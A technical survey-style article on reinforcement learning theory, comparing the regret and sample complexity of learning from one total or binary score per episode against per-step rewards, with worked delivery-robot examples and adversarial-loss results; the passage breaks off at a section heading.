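# Reinforcement learning from one score per episode compared with rewards at every step

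## Episodes, regret and the kinds of feedback a learner can receive

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Most of the theory assumes a reward after every action, but in many tasks this is hard to provide. A person can easily check at the end whether a robot has folded the laundry, or grade a whole car journey, but would struggle to score each movement along the way. The agent then gets a single score after many steps and has to work out which of them contributed to it.

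Proven results on how much more experience an agent needs when it receives one score per episode, rather than every reward, range from no more, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, to exponentially more. The difference depends on what else the agent can observe and what it may assume about the score. The modern theory begins with two papers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) gave the learner only the sum of its rewards. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) gave it only a success-or-failure label.

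### States, actions and episodes

The standard setting is the episodic Markov decision process, in which an agent makes K separate runs, called episodes, each with a horizon of H steps. At every step the agent is in one of S states, picks one of A actions, collects a reward and moves at random to a next state. "Markov" means that the reward and the probabilities of the next states depend only on the current state and action, and perhaps the step number. Some results are for an agent that knows these probabilities in advance (known transitions), and others are for one that must learn them (unknown transitions).

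Suppose a delivery robot works three rounds per shift, so H = 3. Before each round its battery is either full or flat (S = 2), and it can run fast or slow (A = 2). On a full battery, a fast round earns 1 but leaves the battery flat half the time, while a slow round earns 0.6 and keeps it full. On a flat battery, the robot earns nothing. Going slow recharges the battery for the next round, and going fast leaves it flat. Every shift starts with a full battery.

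A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) given the state and the step. Its value is its average total reward over an episode. Anyone who knows the rewards and transitions can find the best policy by working backwards. In the last round, a robot with a full battery should go fast because no rounds follow. One round earlier, it should go slow, which earns 0.6 now and a certain 1 later, for a total of 1.6, compared with an average of 1.5 for going fast. In the first round, it should go fast, which earns 2.3 on average over the episode, compared with 2.2 for going slow. So the best policy is fast, slow, fast, with a value of 2.3.

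We can also compute this value from the policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected number of times the policy visits each state-action pair during an episode. On average, the best policy runs fast on a full battery twice per shift, and runs slow 0.5 times on a full battery and 0.5 times on a flat one. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.3. Efroni and colleagues write this as V = dᵀr, where d is the list of expected visits and r is the list of rewards, and much of the theory of single scores relies on this equation. The value is therefore linear in the unknown rewards, and the total score of one episode is a noisy measurement of it.

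### Regret and the number of episodes

Regret adds up what the learner loses while it learns. If V* is the value of the best policy and Vᵏ the value of the policy that the learner used in episode k, then

Regret(K) = (V* − V¹) + (V* − V²) + … + (V* − Vᴷ).

A robot that always goes fast has a value of 1.75, which is 0.55 below the optimal value, so its regret after a thousand shifts is 550. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of shifts, K, because it never improves. The regret of a learner that does improve grows more slowly than K, typically like √K.

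Sample complexity, the other common measure, is the number of episodes a learner needs before it can output a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a regret bound easily converts into a sample-complexity bound. If we run the algorithm for K episodes and pick one of its K policies at random, that policy's expected shortfall is Regret(K)/K. If the regret is about √(SAH³K), the shortfall is about √(SAH³/K), which falls below ε once K reaches about SAH³/ε². Halving the permitted error therefore requires four times as many episodes. A sample-complexity guarantee does not imply a regret bound, because it covers only the policy output at the end and allows any amount of loss before that.

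Most of these results are stated in notation that omits detail. O(X) means "at most X times some fixed constant", Ω(X) means "at least X times some fixed constant", and Θ(X) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(X), means that logarithmic factors are omitted too. The omitted parts can be large. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proves that the regret of the algorithm UCBVI is, with high probability, at most 30HL√(SAK) + 2500H²S²AL² plus a smaller term, where L is a logarithm of the problem's size. For the delivery robot, with a million shifts and a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails, L is about 22. The leading term is then roughly 4 million and the next is 87 million, although the robot's regret cannot exceed 3 million. Such bounds are useful for showing how regret scales with S, A, H and K, which is the basis for comparing kinds of feedback.

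### What the learner gets to see

Suppose the robot goes fast and earns 1, finds its battery flat and recharges, earning 0, then goes fast again and earns 1. What it learns from that shift depends on the kind of feedback it receives.

| Feedback | What the learner sees | In this shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward table | Its trajectory, and the reward of every state-action pair, visited or not | The path, plus the fact that a slow round on a full battery would have earned 0.6 |
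| Per-step rewards | Its trajectory and the reward of each step it took | The path; 1, 0, 1 |
| Total-score feedback | Its trajectory and the sum | The path; 2 |
| Binary episode feedback | Its trajectory and one label | The path; "success" |
| Total score with hidden steps | The sum alone | 2 |

The learner can compute each signal, down to the total score, from the one above it, but cannot in general recover the higher signal from the lower one. The order of the bottom two rows is partly a matter of taste, because a label with the path and a total without it each contain information the other lacks.

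A learner benefits a good deal from seeing its trajectory. Under the best policy, half the shifts earn 2.6 and half earn 2. A learner that sees its trajectory notices that the two kinds of shift differ only in the middle round, and concludes that going slow on a full battery earns 0.6 more than going slow on a flat one. A learner with hidden steps sees the same policy return 2.6 on some shifts and 2 on others, but can't tell why.

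Papers use similar names for different settings. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) uses "bandit" or "semi-bandit" for per-step rewards and "full-bandit" for a total score with visible steps. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) uses "fully bandit" for a total score with hidden steps, which is a much harder problem.

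In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead use the terms "process reward" and "outcome reward". They define an outcome reward as a single number whose mean, given the trajectory, equals the sum of the hidden step rewards. If totals lie between 0 and 1, a label that is 1 for success and 0 for failure fits this definition when the probability of success equals the total. So a binary label is sometimes a very noisy measurement of the total. The problem is different when the probability of success is a nonlinear function of the total, as in the S-shaped logistic model that Chatterji and colleagues use.

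*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) covers intermediate cases, in which an episode is divided into m segments and the learner receives either a sum of rewards or a binary label for each one. A single segment is equivalent to the once-per-episode settings, while H segments (one for each step) with sum feedback are equivalent to per-step rewards.

### The benchmark: what learning costs with per-step rewards

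When per-step rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the transitions are unknown, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee is H√(SAK) if the transitions are the same at every step, and √(SAH³K) if they may differ from step to step. Both rates hold up to constants and logarithmic factors, once K is large.

UCBVI reaches these rates by optimism. It estimates the transitions from counts, adds a bonus to the value of each state-action pair that shrinks with more visits, plans backwards using these inflated values, and follows the resulting policy. The policy is good if the inflated values are about right, and if they are too high, the agent visits the overrated pairs and their bonuses shrink. Either way, the regret cannot be much more than the sum of the bonuses for the pairs the agent visits.

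That sum also explains the formulas, because it splits into two factors, one for how rarely the agent has visited each pair and one for how much the value of the next state varies. When every step has its own transitions, the algorithm keeps SAH separate counters, and the visit factor is about √(SAH). The variances add up to at most H² per episode, because the total reward is always between 0 and H, so the other factor is √(KH²). The product is √(SAH³K). When all steps share the same transitions, the algorithm can pool its counts into SA counters, which removes a factor of √H from the product.

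No algorithm can do better in the worst case. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove lower bounds of the same order using a family of problems in which one state gives reward for the rest of the episode. The agent can slightly raise its chance of ending in that state only by leaving a waiting state at a particular step, reaching a particular state and taking a particular action there. This amounts to searching among roughly HSA slot machines with payouts of order H. Their lower bounds on sample complexity are of order SAH³/ε², or SAH²/ε² when the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

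This benchmark is also a lower bound on regret under weaker feedback, since a learner with per-step rewards could always add them up and discard the individual values. The difficulty it measures comes almost entirely from learning the transitions. Azar and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rewards, and remark that dropping this assumption poses no real difficulty, since every visit to a state-action pair yields a direct sample of its reward. A single score per episode removes those samples, which makes the rewards hard to learn too.

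### Why papers seem to disagree about the same rate

Papers state the benchmark in different ways, mostly because their conventions differ. Some allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so an episode can earn up to H, while others cap the whole episode's reward at 1. Papers also count states differently. Some use layered states, meaning that each step has its own separate set, so the robot's "full battery in round 1" and "full battery in round 2" are two states. With S states per step, the layered count is X = HS.

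| | At most 1 per step | At most 1 per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Same transitions at every step | H√(SAK) | √(SAK) |
| Transitions may differ, S states per step | √(SAH³K) | √(SAHK) |
| The same problem with X = HS layered states | H√(XAK) | √(XAK) |

Dividing regret by H converts it from the left column to the right. For sample complexity, the conversion replaces ε with Hε, which turns SAH³/ε² into SAH/ε². Replacing the number of states with HS in a formula converts it from a layered count to an unlayered one. For example, in research on changing losses, Lancewicki and Mansour note that a published bound of H²S√(AK) for layered states becomes H³S√(AK) in their notation, and they call such differences "rather artificial".

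When an episode's total reward is capped at 1, the whole reward may come in a single step. Dividing rewards of at most 1 per step by H also keeps the total within 1, but it limits each step's reward to 1/H. A theorem for the capped convention therefore covers more cases and needs its own proof. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound of Õ(√(SAK) + S⁸A³) for this convention when transitions are the same at every step. H does not appear in the bound, even inside a logarithm.

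Papers also define T differently. Azar and colleagues use it for the number of steps, KH, so their rate of √(HSAT) equals H√(SAK). Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use it for the number of episodes. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the lower bound as H√(SAT), which equals H√(SAK) if T is the number of episodes and √(SAH³K) if it is the number of steps. Chatterji and colleagues make a different slip when they quote the per-step benchmark as √(HSAN) for N episodes. That rate fits a reward capped at 1 per episode if transitions may differ between steps, but in their own model transitions do not differ, so the matching rate would be √(SAN).

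### A late reward is not a summed reward

A score that arrives at the end of an episode need not be total-score feedback. Suppose the robot's owner gives a reward of 1 if the battery is full after the last round, and 0 for anything else. The robot observes a reward of zero at every earlier step, so this is ordinary per-step feedback and the benchmark √(SAH³K) holds unchanged. The delay can still make a badly designed algorithm learn very slowly. Azar and colleagues note that agents that explore by occasional random moves may need exponentially long to learn. The cause is the way they explore, and an optimistic algorithm fixes it without richer feedback.

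Now suppose the owner reports only that the shift earned 2. Several rounds contributed, and information is lost because the robot does not know how much each one added. The problem is manageable because we assume that the score is a sum of rewards that each depend on one state and one action.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* that treating an episode's score as a sum of per-step rewards is an extra assumption. It suits quantities that add up, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes. In general, a score can depend on the whole trajectory in any way, and in the worst case the learner would have to try every trajectory to know what each is worth. With four state-action pairs and 20 steps, there may be as many as 4²⁰ trajectories, about a trillion. If the score is a sum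 and a pair earns the same reward whenever it occurs, there are only four unknown numbers to learn.

Including the entire history in the state always restores the Markov property. The score then depends only on the final state, so the problem can be treated as one where every reward before the last step is zero. But the number of states, S, becomes the number of possible histories, which makes a regret bound that grows with √S too large to be of much use.

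## One noisy total per episode

How much a learner loses by seeing only its total score depends on how noisy that total is. In an illustrative example (not a published result), an agent makes H choices per episode, each between left and right, and no choice affects a later one. Each option gives a reward of 1 or 0 with roughly even odds, but at every step one of the two gives 1 slightly more often. The agent chooses at random for n episodes. Then, for each step, it compares the average total score of the episodes in which it went left with that of the episodes in which it went right. The difference estimates how much better one option is at that step.

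If the agent sees the reward for each step, the score for a step is a coin flip with a variance of 1/4. Each average covers about n/2 episodes, so the difference between two averages has a variance of 1/n. If the agent sees only the total, its score is the sum of H independent coin flips and has a variance of H/4, so the variance of the difference is H/n. Now suppose a grader reports the total as either H or 0, and reports H with a probability equal to the total divided by H. The report is right on average, but its variance is about H²/4, so the variance of the difference is about H²/n.

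The agent then picks the option that looks better at each step. It picks the wrong one only if the error in its estimate is larger than the true difference, so it can't lose more at that step than the error. Adding up the typical errors over all H steps gives a rough limit on the policy's loss per episode.

| What the agent sees | Variance of each estimate | Errors added over H choices | H = 10, n = 10,000 | H = 100, n = 10,000 |
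|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step rewards | 1/n | √(H²/n) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total, independent noise at each step | H/n | √(H³/n) | 0.32 | 10 |
| Total reported as 0 or H | H²/n | √(H⁴/n) | 1 | 100 |

The total can't exceed H, so an error of 100 when H = 100 means the agent has learned essentially nothing. To reduce the error to 1, the agent would need 10,000 episodes with per-step rewards, 1 million with ordinary totals and 100 million with all-or-nothing totals.

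Adding up the rewards does little harm by itself. If every option always paid the same amount, H + 1 suitably varied episodes would be enough to work out all H differences exactly, by solving a set of linear equations. The trouble is that the noise from every step ends up in the estimate for each one. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows like √H, but an all-or-nothing report has an error of order H. (H² is also the optimal dependence on the horizon that Lancewicki and Mansour prove for losses that change from episode to episode, when the transitions are known.)

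The noise would be smaller than in any of these cases if the rewards were fixed and the only error were a grader's mistake of constant size in the final total. An agent that corrects for its other choices could then estimate each difference with a variance of order 1/n, as it would with per-step rewards.

### Working out step rewards from totals

In this example the agent can vary each choice freely, but in most problems a choice also affects which states come next. Efroni and colleagues handle this with least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear formula to noisy data. They assume that transitions and average rewards are the same at every step, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1 with independent noise. After each episode the agent counts how often it visited each state-action pair. The total should equal the sum of each count times that pair's unknown average reward, plus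 noise.

The delivery robot, whose rewards have no noise, needs only four shifts to work out all its rewards:

| What happened | Full, fast | Full, slow | Flat, fast | Flat, slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow, slow | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Fast (battery stays full), slow, fast | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Fast (battery goes flat), slow, fast | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast (battery goes flat), fast, fast | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

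The first shift implies that a slow round on a full battery earns 0.6. The second then implies that a fast round on a full battery earns 1, and the last two imply that both actions earn nothing on a flat battery.

When totals are noisy, no list of rewards fits all of them exactly. The least-squares estimate is the list that minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed totals, plus a small penalty, λ, on large rewards, which keeps the answer well defined when there is little data. In matrix form,

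r̂ = A⁻¹DᵀV, where A = DᵀD + λI.

Each row of D contains the counts from one episode, V is the list of totals, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix A records how much evidence the agent has about each combination of rewards.

Some rewards stay undetermined no matter how much data the agent collects. If the robot had to leave its dock once and return to it once in every shift, it could never determine how much of the total came from leaving and how much from returning. Similarly, if rewards may depend on the round, adding 0.1 to every reward in round 1 and subtracting 0.1 from every reward in round 2 leaves all totals unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the agent only needs to predict totals.

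The error bound of Efroni and colleagues also depends on which pairs a policy visits. A policy with expected visits d has width w(d) = √(dᵀA⁻¹d), which is small if past episodes covered the combination of pairs that the policy visits and large otherwise. With high probability, the error in the predicted value is at most l × w(d) for every policy at once, where l is about √(SAH), up to logarithmic factors. The √H in l comes from the independent noise. Given the visit counts, the total is a sum of H independent numbers between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most √H/2.

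### Treating each policy as an arm of a bandit

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy payoff for that option only. In a linear bandit, each option is a list of known numbers, and its average payoff is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. An agent that knows the transitions can calculate any policy's expected visits d in advance, and the policy's value is dᵀr. So learning from totals is a linear bandit in which the options are policies and the unknown weights are the SA entries of r.

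Efroni and colleagues pair each total with the visits that actually occurred, whereas a standard linear-bandit algorithm would use the expected visits of the policy that produced the total. An agent that doesn't know the transitions can only estimate the expected visits, and errors in those estimates would distort its estimates of the rewards. The observed counts are correct even when the agent's model of the transitions is wrong.

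Observed counts also explain some of the variation between episodes. For example, they fully account for the difference between the robot's shifts of 2.6 and 2, which an agent using expected visits would have to treat as noise. In other problems, luck early in the episode can change the total by an amount of order H, which would make this noise as large as the noise in an all-or-nothing report.

The paper's simplest algorithm adapts OFUL, an optimistic method for linear bandits, and assumes known transitions. Before each episode, it chooses the policy with the largest optimistic value, dᵀr̂ + l × w(d), which is the highest value the policy could plausibly have. If the error bound holds, the best policy's true value is no higher than the chosen policy's optimistic value. The regret in an episode is therefore at most the gap between the chosen policy's optimistic and true values, and this gap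 is at most 2l × w(d).

The remaining step is to show that the sum of the chosen policies' widths is small. For ordinary linear bandits, the elliptical potential lemma shows this. Each time the learner tries an option, it gains evidence that shrinks that option's width in later rounds, so the sum of the widths over K rounds grows only like √K.

The lemma doesn't apply directly here, because the widths are those of the expected visits, while the evidence in A comes from the observed visits. So Efroni and colleagues prove a variant, the expected elliptical potential lemma, in three steps:

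1. The expected visits are the average of the observed visits, and the width is a convex function. The width of the average is therefore at most the average of the widths.
2. In each episode, the width of the observed visits differs from its average by a random amount with mean zero. These differences mostly cancel out, and add at most a term of order √K.
3. What is left is the sum of the widths of the observed visits, and the usual lemma covers that.

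With λ = H, the sum of the widths is about √(SAHK). Multiplying by l, which is about √(SAH), gives a regret of SAH√K, up to logarithms.

This algorithm is hard to run. Planning backwards works for ordinary rewards because a policy's value is a sum of contributions from each step. The width is not such a sum, since the benefit of visiting one pair depends on which other pairs the policy visits in the same episode. To find the best policy, the algorithm has to maximise a convex function, which is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

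### Exploring with random noise

Thompson sampling, a much older idea, avoids this search. The agent adds random noise to its estimated rewards, with more noise where it has less evidence, and then plans as if the noisy rewards were the true ones. Sometimes the noise makes a little-known policy look attractive, so the agent tries it and learns from the outcome. Because each state-action pair still has its own reward, the agent can again plan backwards.

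With known transitions, Efroni and colleagues prove that the regret of this method is about √(S³A³H²K), which is √(SA) times the regret of the optimistic algorithm. A similar gap exists for linear bandits in general, where the guarantee for Thompson sampling with m unknown numbers is worse than OFUL's by a factor of √m. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether the special structure of the problem could remove the √(SA) factor.

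Their main algorithm, UCBVI-TS, also learns the transitions, estimating them from counts as UCBVI does. To make the agent explore the transitions, it adds an optimistic bonus of about H/√N to the reward of each state-action pair, where N is the number of past visits to that pair. It also adds random noise to the estimated rewards so that the agent explores to learn them. The regret is about √(S⁴A³H³K) when SA is at least H, which is √(SH) times the bound for Thompson sampling with known transitions.

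UCBVI-TS is practical for problems of moderate size. It takes on the order of (SA)³ + S²A(H + A) operations per episode. For 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the first term is a billion and the second is 11 million. The first term comes from preparing the noise, which requires a matrix decomposition. A variant updates its matrix only when the determinant of the matrix A has grown by some factor, such as 2. In this example, that would happen at most about 17,000 times in a million episodes, and the leading term of the regret bound would not change.

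An agent can also learn without estimating rewards. REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient method, needs only the actions taken and the total score, and it adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to that score. But Efroni and colleagues point out that it may need a number of episodes exponential in H when good outcomes are hard to find. They conjecture that adding an exploration bonus would make that number polynomial.

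### Removing a factor of √H

The bound for UCBVI-TS is √(S³A²H) times the per-step benchmark, which is H√(SAK) when transitions are the same at every step. For the problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a factor of 100,000. These are upper bounds, so learning from totals may not be this much worse. Efroni and colleagues asked how much of the gap was due to their method.

They had already suggested looking at linear bandits, where the optimal regret with m unknown numbers and noise of size √H is about m√(HK). For m = SA this is SA√(HK), which is smaller than their own bound for known transitions by a factor of √H. They didn't know whether the regret could be lower still, because policies are a highly structured set of options. Some bandit algorithms have a regret that depends on the logarithm of the number of options, but this doesn't help much here, because there are as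 many as A^(SH) deterministic policies and the logarithm of that number is of order SH.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* reaches SA√(HK) with an algorithm called E-LinUCB. In the earlier analysis, a policy the agent knows little about can have a width of up to √H, which raises the bound for the whole run. E-LinUCB begins with a phase of pure exploration, using a mix of policies calculated to give as much evidence as possible about the combination of rewards that is hardest to measure. Statisticians call this E-optimal design. After this phase, no policy has a width above 1, so the factor of √H disappears.

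The exploration phase can be very long. Its length is proportional to z²H⁴, where z is large if some combination of rewards is hard to measure. Since the visits in an episode add up to H, z is at least SA/H², so the phase lasts at least about 31(SA)² episodes times a logarithmic factor. With 100 states, 10 actions and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that is about 370 million episodes. The method also assumes that the agent can, in principle, determine every reward from totals. This rules out cases like the robot's compulsory departure and return, unless we first merge their two rewards into a single unknown.

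The same paper proves a lower bound of √(SAHK) for known transitions. This settles the dependence on H in that setting, but the upper bound is still larger by a factor of √(SA). *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap for a broader class of problems, in which d known features describe each state-action pair and the average reward is linear in them. Its upper and lower bounds are both d√(HK), up to logarithmic factors. An ordinary table of states and actions is a special case with d = SA, but the lower bound for the broader class need not hold for tables.

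*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* gives a second algorithm, LinUCB-Tran, for unknown transitions. The table compares the bounds when transitions and average rewards are the same at every step.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Regret, up to logarithms | Efficient to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFUL for totals | Known | √(S²A²H²K) | No |
| Thompson sampling | Known | √(S³A³H²K) | Yes |
| E-LinUCB | Known | √(S²A²HK), plus the exploration phase | No |
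| UCBVI-TS | Unknown | √(S⁴A³H³K), if SA ≥ H | Yes |
| LinUCB-Tran | Unknown | √(S⁵A⁴H²K) | No |
| UCBVI, with per-step rewards | Unknown | √(SAH²K) | Yes |

LinUCB-Tran's bound matches the per-step benchmark in H and K, but grows faster with the number of states S and the number of actions A. It is better than the UCBVI-TS bound only when episodes are longer than SA steps.

### Reaching the per-step rate

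The strongest result for noisy totals also matches the benchmark's dependence on S and A. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give an algorithm whose regret is asymptotically Õ(√(SAH³K)). This is the per-step benchmark for unknown transitions that may differ from step to step, with S states at each step. If transitions were the same at every step, the benchmark would be H√(SAK), and the new bound would be larger by a factor of √H.

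In the step-dependent setting, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors, because the lower bound for per-step rewards also holds for totals. So in the worst case, when K is large enough, learning from totals is no harder than learning from per-step rewards, up to those factors.

For 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the new bound is smaller than the UCBVI-TS bound by a factor of 100 million. Lancewicki and Mansour list the UCBVI-TS bound as √(H⁷S⁴A³K) in the step-dependent convention, which matches the original formula with S replaced by HS.

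Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to two ingredients. One is a tighter confidence region for the rewards, meaning a smaller set of reward lists that are consistent with the data. They needed this because the standard linear-bandit rate is too high by a factor of √(SA), even if the agent already knows the transitions. When rewards can depend on the step, there are HSA unknown numbers, and with noise of size √H the standard rate is HSA√(HK). The standard method treats the unknown numbers as if an option could combine them in any way, but an episode includes only one state-action pair at each step.

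They also use a reference transition model to help guide exploration. E-LinUCB is given the transitions, so it can calculate which pairs each policy is likely to visit and plan its exploration phase accordingly. An agent that has to learn the transitions can't calculate this exactly, so it needs an approximate model to judge which policies will produce informative episodes.

### Why hiding the step rewards can cost nothing

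This result differs from the left-or-right example, where going from per-step rewards to totals raised the error by a factor of √H. In that example, choices had no effect on later states. When choices do affect later states, and the agent has to learn how, even an agent with per-step rewards faces much more noise.

To judge an action, an agent must estimate both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. In the analysis of UCBVI, the variances of the next states' values add up to at most H² per episode, or H per step on average. So even with per-step rewards, each with a variance of at most 1/4, the agent's estimate of an action's value may be subject to noise with a variance of order H. This is why its worst-case regret is √(SAH³K) rather than √(SAH²K).

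The noise in a total also has a variance of order H, provided that the noise at each step is independent. An agent that learns from totals has to average out this noise as well as the noise from the transitions. Their contributions to the regret add together, so the regret rises by at most a constant factor, which Õ notation omits.

Hiding the individual rewards also takes away almost no information in the problems that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use for their lower bound. The agent can see from its path whether it reached the rewarding state, and the difficulty of these problems doesn't come from having to find out which state is rewarding.

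Something similar happens when transitions and average rewards are the same at every step. With known transitions, E-LinUCB learns the rewards with regret of SA√(HK), while the benchmark regret for learning the transitions is H√(SAK). The regret from learning the rewards grows more slowly with the episode length H, and is smaller when H is greater than SA.

All this depends on the noise being independent across steps. Suppose the grader again reports the total as either 0 or H. The variance of the report is then of order H², which is H times as large as before. The errors in the left-or-right example add up to √(H⁴/n), while random transitions raise the error of an agent with per-step rewards only to √(H³/n), so the gap is again a factor of √H. The error therefore depends heavily on whether the total is a sum of independently noisy rewards or a single random choice between 0 and H with the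 same mean, even though both satisfy the definition of an outcome reward.

A similar match between totals and per-step rewards exists for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

### Easy problems and short runs

Two algorithms can have the same worst-case regret and still perform very differently on a given problem. Zhang and colleagues' theorem compares the hardest problems for each kind of feedback. Many real problems are much easier, especially for an agent that sees every reward.

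Suppose the left-or-right example has 100 steps, and at each step the better option gives a reward of 1 60 per cent of the time and the worse one 40 per cent. To identify all 100 better options with high confidence, the standard error of each estimate should be about 0.05, a quarter of the 0.2 difference between the options' average rewards. With random choices, this takes 400 episodes with per-step rewards, 40,000 with totals and 4 million with all-or-nothing totals. Because there are no random transitions to learn, the agent with per-step rewards avoids the noise that would have made it do no better than the others. The agent that sees totals gains much less from the lack of random transitions, because its noise comes from the rewards themselves.

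Easy problems do help agents that learn from totals in another way. Liu and colleagues note that when the losses come from a fixed random process, algorithms by Ito and co-authors (2025) learn from totals with regret that grows only logarithmically with K. When good policies are clearly better than bad ones, an agent can stop making serious mistakes fairly early. But logarithmic growth in K doesn't determine how the regret depends on H. In the example above, an agent with totals needs 100 times as many episodes as one with per-step rewards to settle on the best policy, after which neither adds any regret.

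Regret over K episodes can never exceed HK, so a bound of √(SAH³K) is informative only when K is greater than SAH. For 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, that means more than 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Guarantees often take far longer than this to reach their stated rate. According to Azar and colleagues, the original guarantee for UCBVI reaches its rate once the total number of steps is at least H³S³A, which works out at 100 billion episodes for the same problem. Later work on per-step rewards removed this requirement, and some algorithms now have regret of at most the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK, up to logarithms, for any number of episodes. The guarantee for totals is weaker in this respect because it is asymptotic. An agent that learns from totals could do much worse than one with per-step rewards for a long time before the two rates match.

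## Losses that change from episode to episode

Fitting one list of average rewards to many totals only makes sense if those averages stay the same. In practice they often change. A delivery robot's customers may want different things each week, and the fastest route through a computer network depends on who else is using it. To avoid assuming anything about how the rewards change, theorists imagine an adversary that sets new rewards for every episode, and they look for guarantees that hold whatever it picks.

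Papers on this setting use losses, which the learner tries to minimize, instead of rewards. Subtracting each reward from 1 turns it into a loss. Each action has a loss between 0 and 1 in each state and step, so an episode's total loss lies between 0 and H. In most of the results below, the adversary fixes all the losses before the first episode. It may know the learner's algorithm, but not how the learner's random choices will turn out.

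The transitions generally have to stay the same from episode to episode. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that learning with low regret is impossible in general if an adversary can also change the transitions at will. However, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*, mention an algorithm that tolerates arbitrary transitions in C episodes, though its regret bound of about C√K + C² is meaningless once C reaches √K.

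Regret now compares the learner with the single policy that would have had the lowest total loss over all K episodes. This can be a weak benchmark. If the better of two actions switches every episode, every fixed policy picks the worse one half the time, and a learner with zero regret may do no better.

### Why regression fails

The optimistic least-squares algorithm of Efroni and colleagues makes no random choices, so an adversary can simulate it to predict what it will do. Suppose each episode consists of one choice between left and right. The adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the option the algorithm will choose and 0 to the other. After K episodes, the algorithm's total loss is K. The two options' total losses also add up to K, so one of them has a total of at most K/2. The algorithm's regret is therefore at least K/2, or at least 1/2 per episode on average, however large K is.

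Choosing at random prevents this, but a regression estimate can still mix the effect of an action with the effect of time. Suppose an agent mostly goes left in the first half of the run, when both options have a loss of 0.2, and mostly right in the second half, when both have a loss of 0.8. A regression would estimate a much higher loss for going right, although the two options were equally good in every episode.

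Importance weighting avoids the problem by estimating each episode's losses separately. Suppose an agent has a 1/4 chance of going left, where it would lose 0.5. If it goes left, it divides the loss by the probability and records 2 for left. If it goes right, it records 0 for left. The average record is 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, which is the true loss of going left in that episode, whatever happened in the others. Adding up an option's records gives an unbiased estimate of what it would have lost over the whole run, but the estimates for rarely chosen options are very noisy.

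An agent that knows the transitions can apply this idea to whole policies, because a policy's expected loss is still linear in its expected visits. The problem becomes a linear bandit whose weights change each round. Lancewicki and Mansour calculate that existing bandit algorithms have a regret of H²S√(AK) if computing time is ignored, and H²SA√K if the algorithm must run efficiently.

### When the agent doesn't play what it intended

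Importance weighting requires the agent to know how likely it was to visit each state, which it can't calculate without knowing the transitions. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, were the first to handle changing losses, total scores and unknown transitions together. They reduce the problem to what they call a distorted linear bandit, in which the option played differs slightly from the one the learner picks.

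Their algorithm divides the run into epochs, and starts a new one whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled. During an epoch, the agent works with a fixed estimate of the transitions:

1. It considers all occupancy measures that are consistent with its estimate and the margin of error around it. With high probability, this set includes the occupancy measure of the best policy.
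2. It picks one of them, y, and follows the corresponding policy.
3. Because the estimate is slightly wrong, the policy's true occupancy measure is some other list, z. The distance between y and z is at most the margin of error summed over the pairs that the policy visits.
4. The agent sees its trajectory, which is a random sample with average z, and its total loss.

The usual loss estimate would be unbiased if y and z were equal, but the distortion makes it biased, most of all for policies very unlike the one the agent is following. Subtracting the largest possible bias from each policy's estimated loss can correct for this, but the resulting function is hard to optimise.

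The efficient version instead raises its learning rate after each episode, by more if the agent passed through states and actions whose transitions it knows poorly. In the regret analysis, every such increase contributes a negative term that grows with the distance between the agent's current choice and the best policy. The bias grows with the same distance, so the two cancel. (Most online algorithms keep their learning rate constant or lower it over time.)

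Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues prove a regret bound of √K times a polynomial in H, S and A, but don't work out the polynomial. Lancewicki and Mansour give the bound as H⁵S⁶A^2.5 √K. For 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this bound exceeds the largest possible regret, HK, until K reaches about 10⁴⁵ episodes. The result therefore shows that learning is possible in principle, but gives little information about how fast it happens.

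### Splitting the regret into small bandit problems

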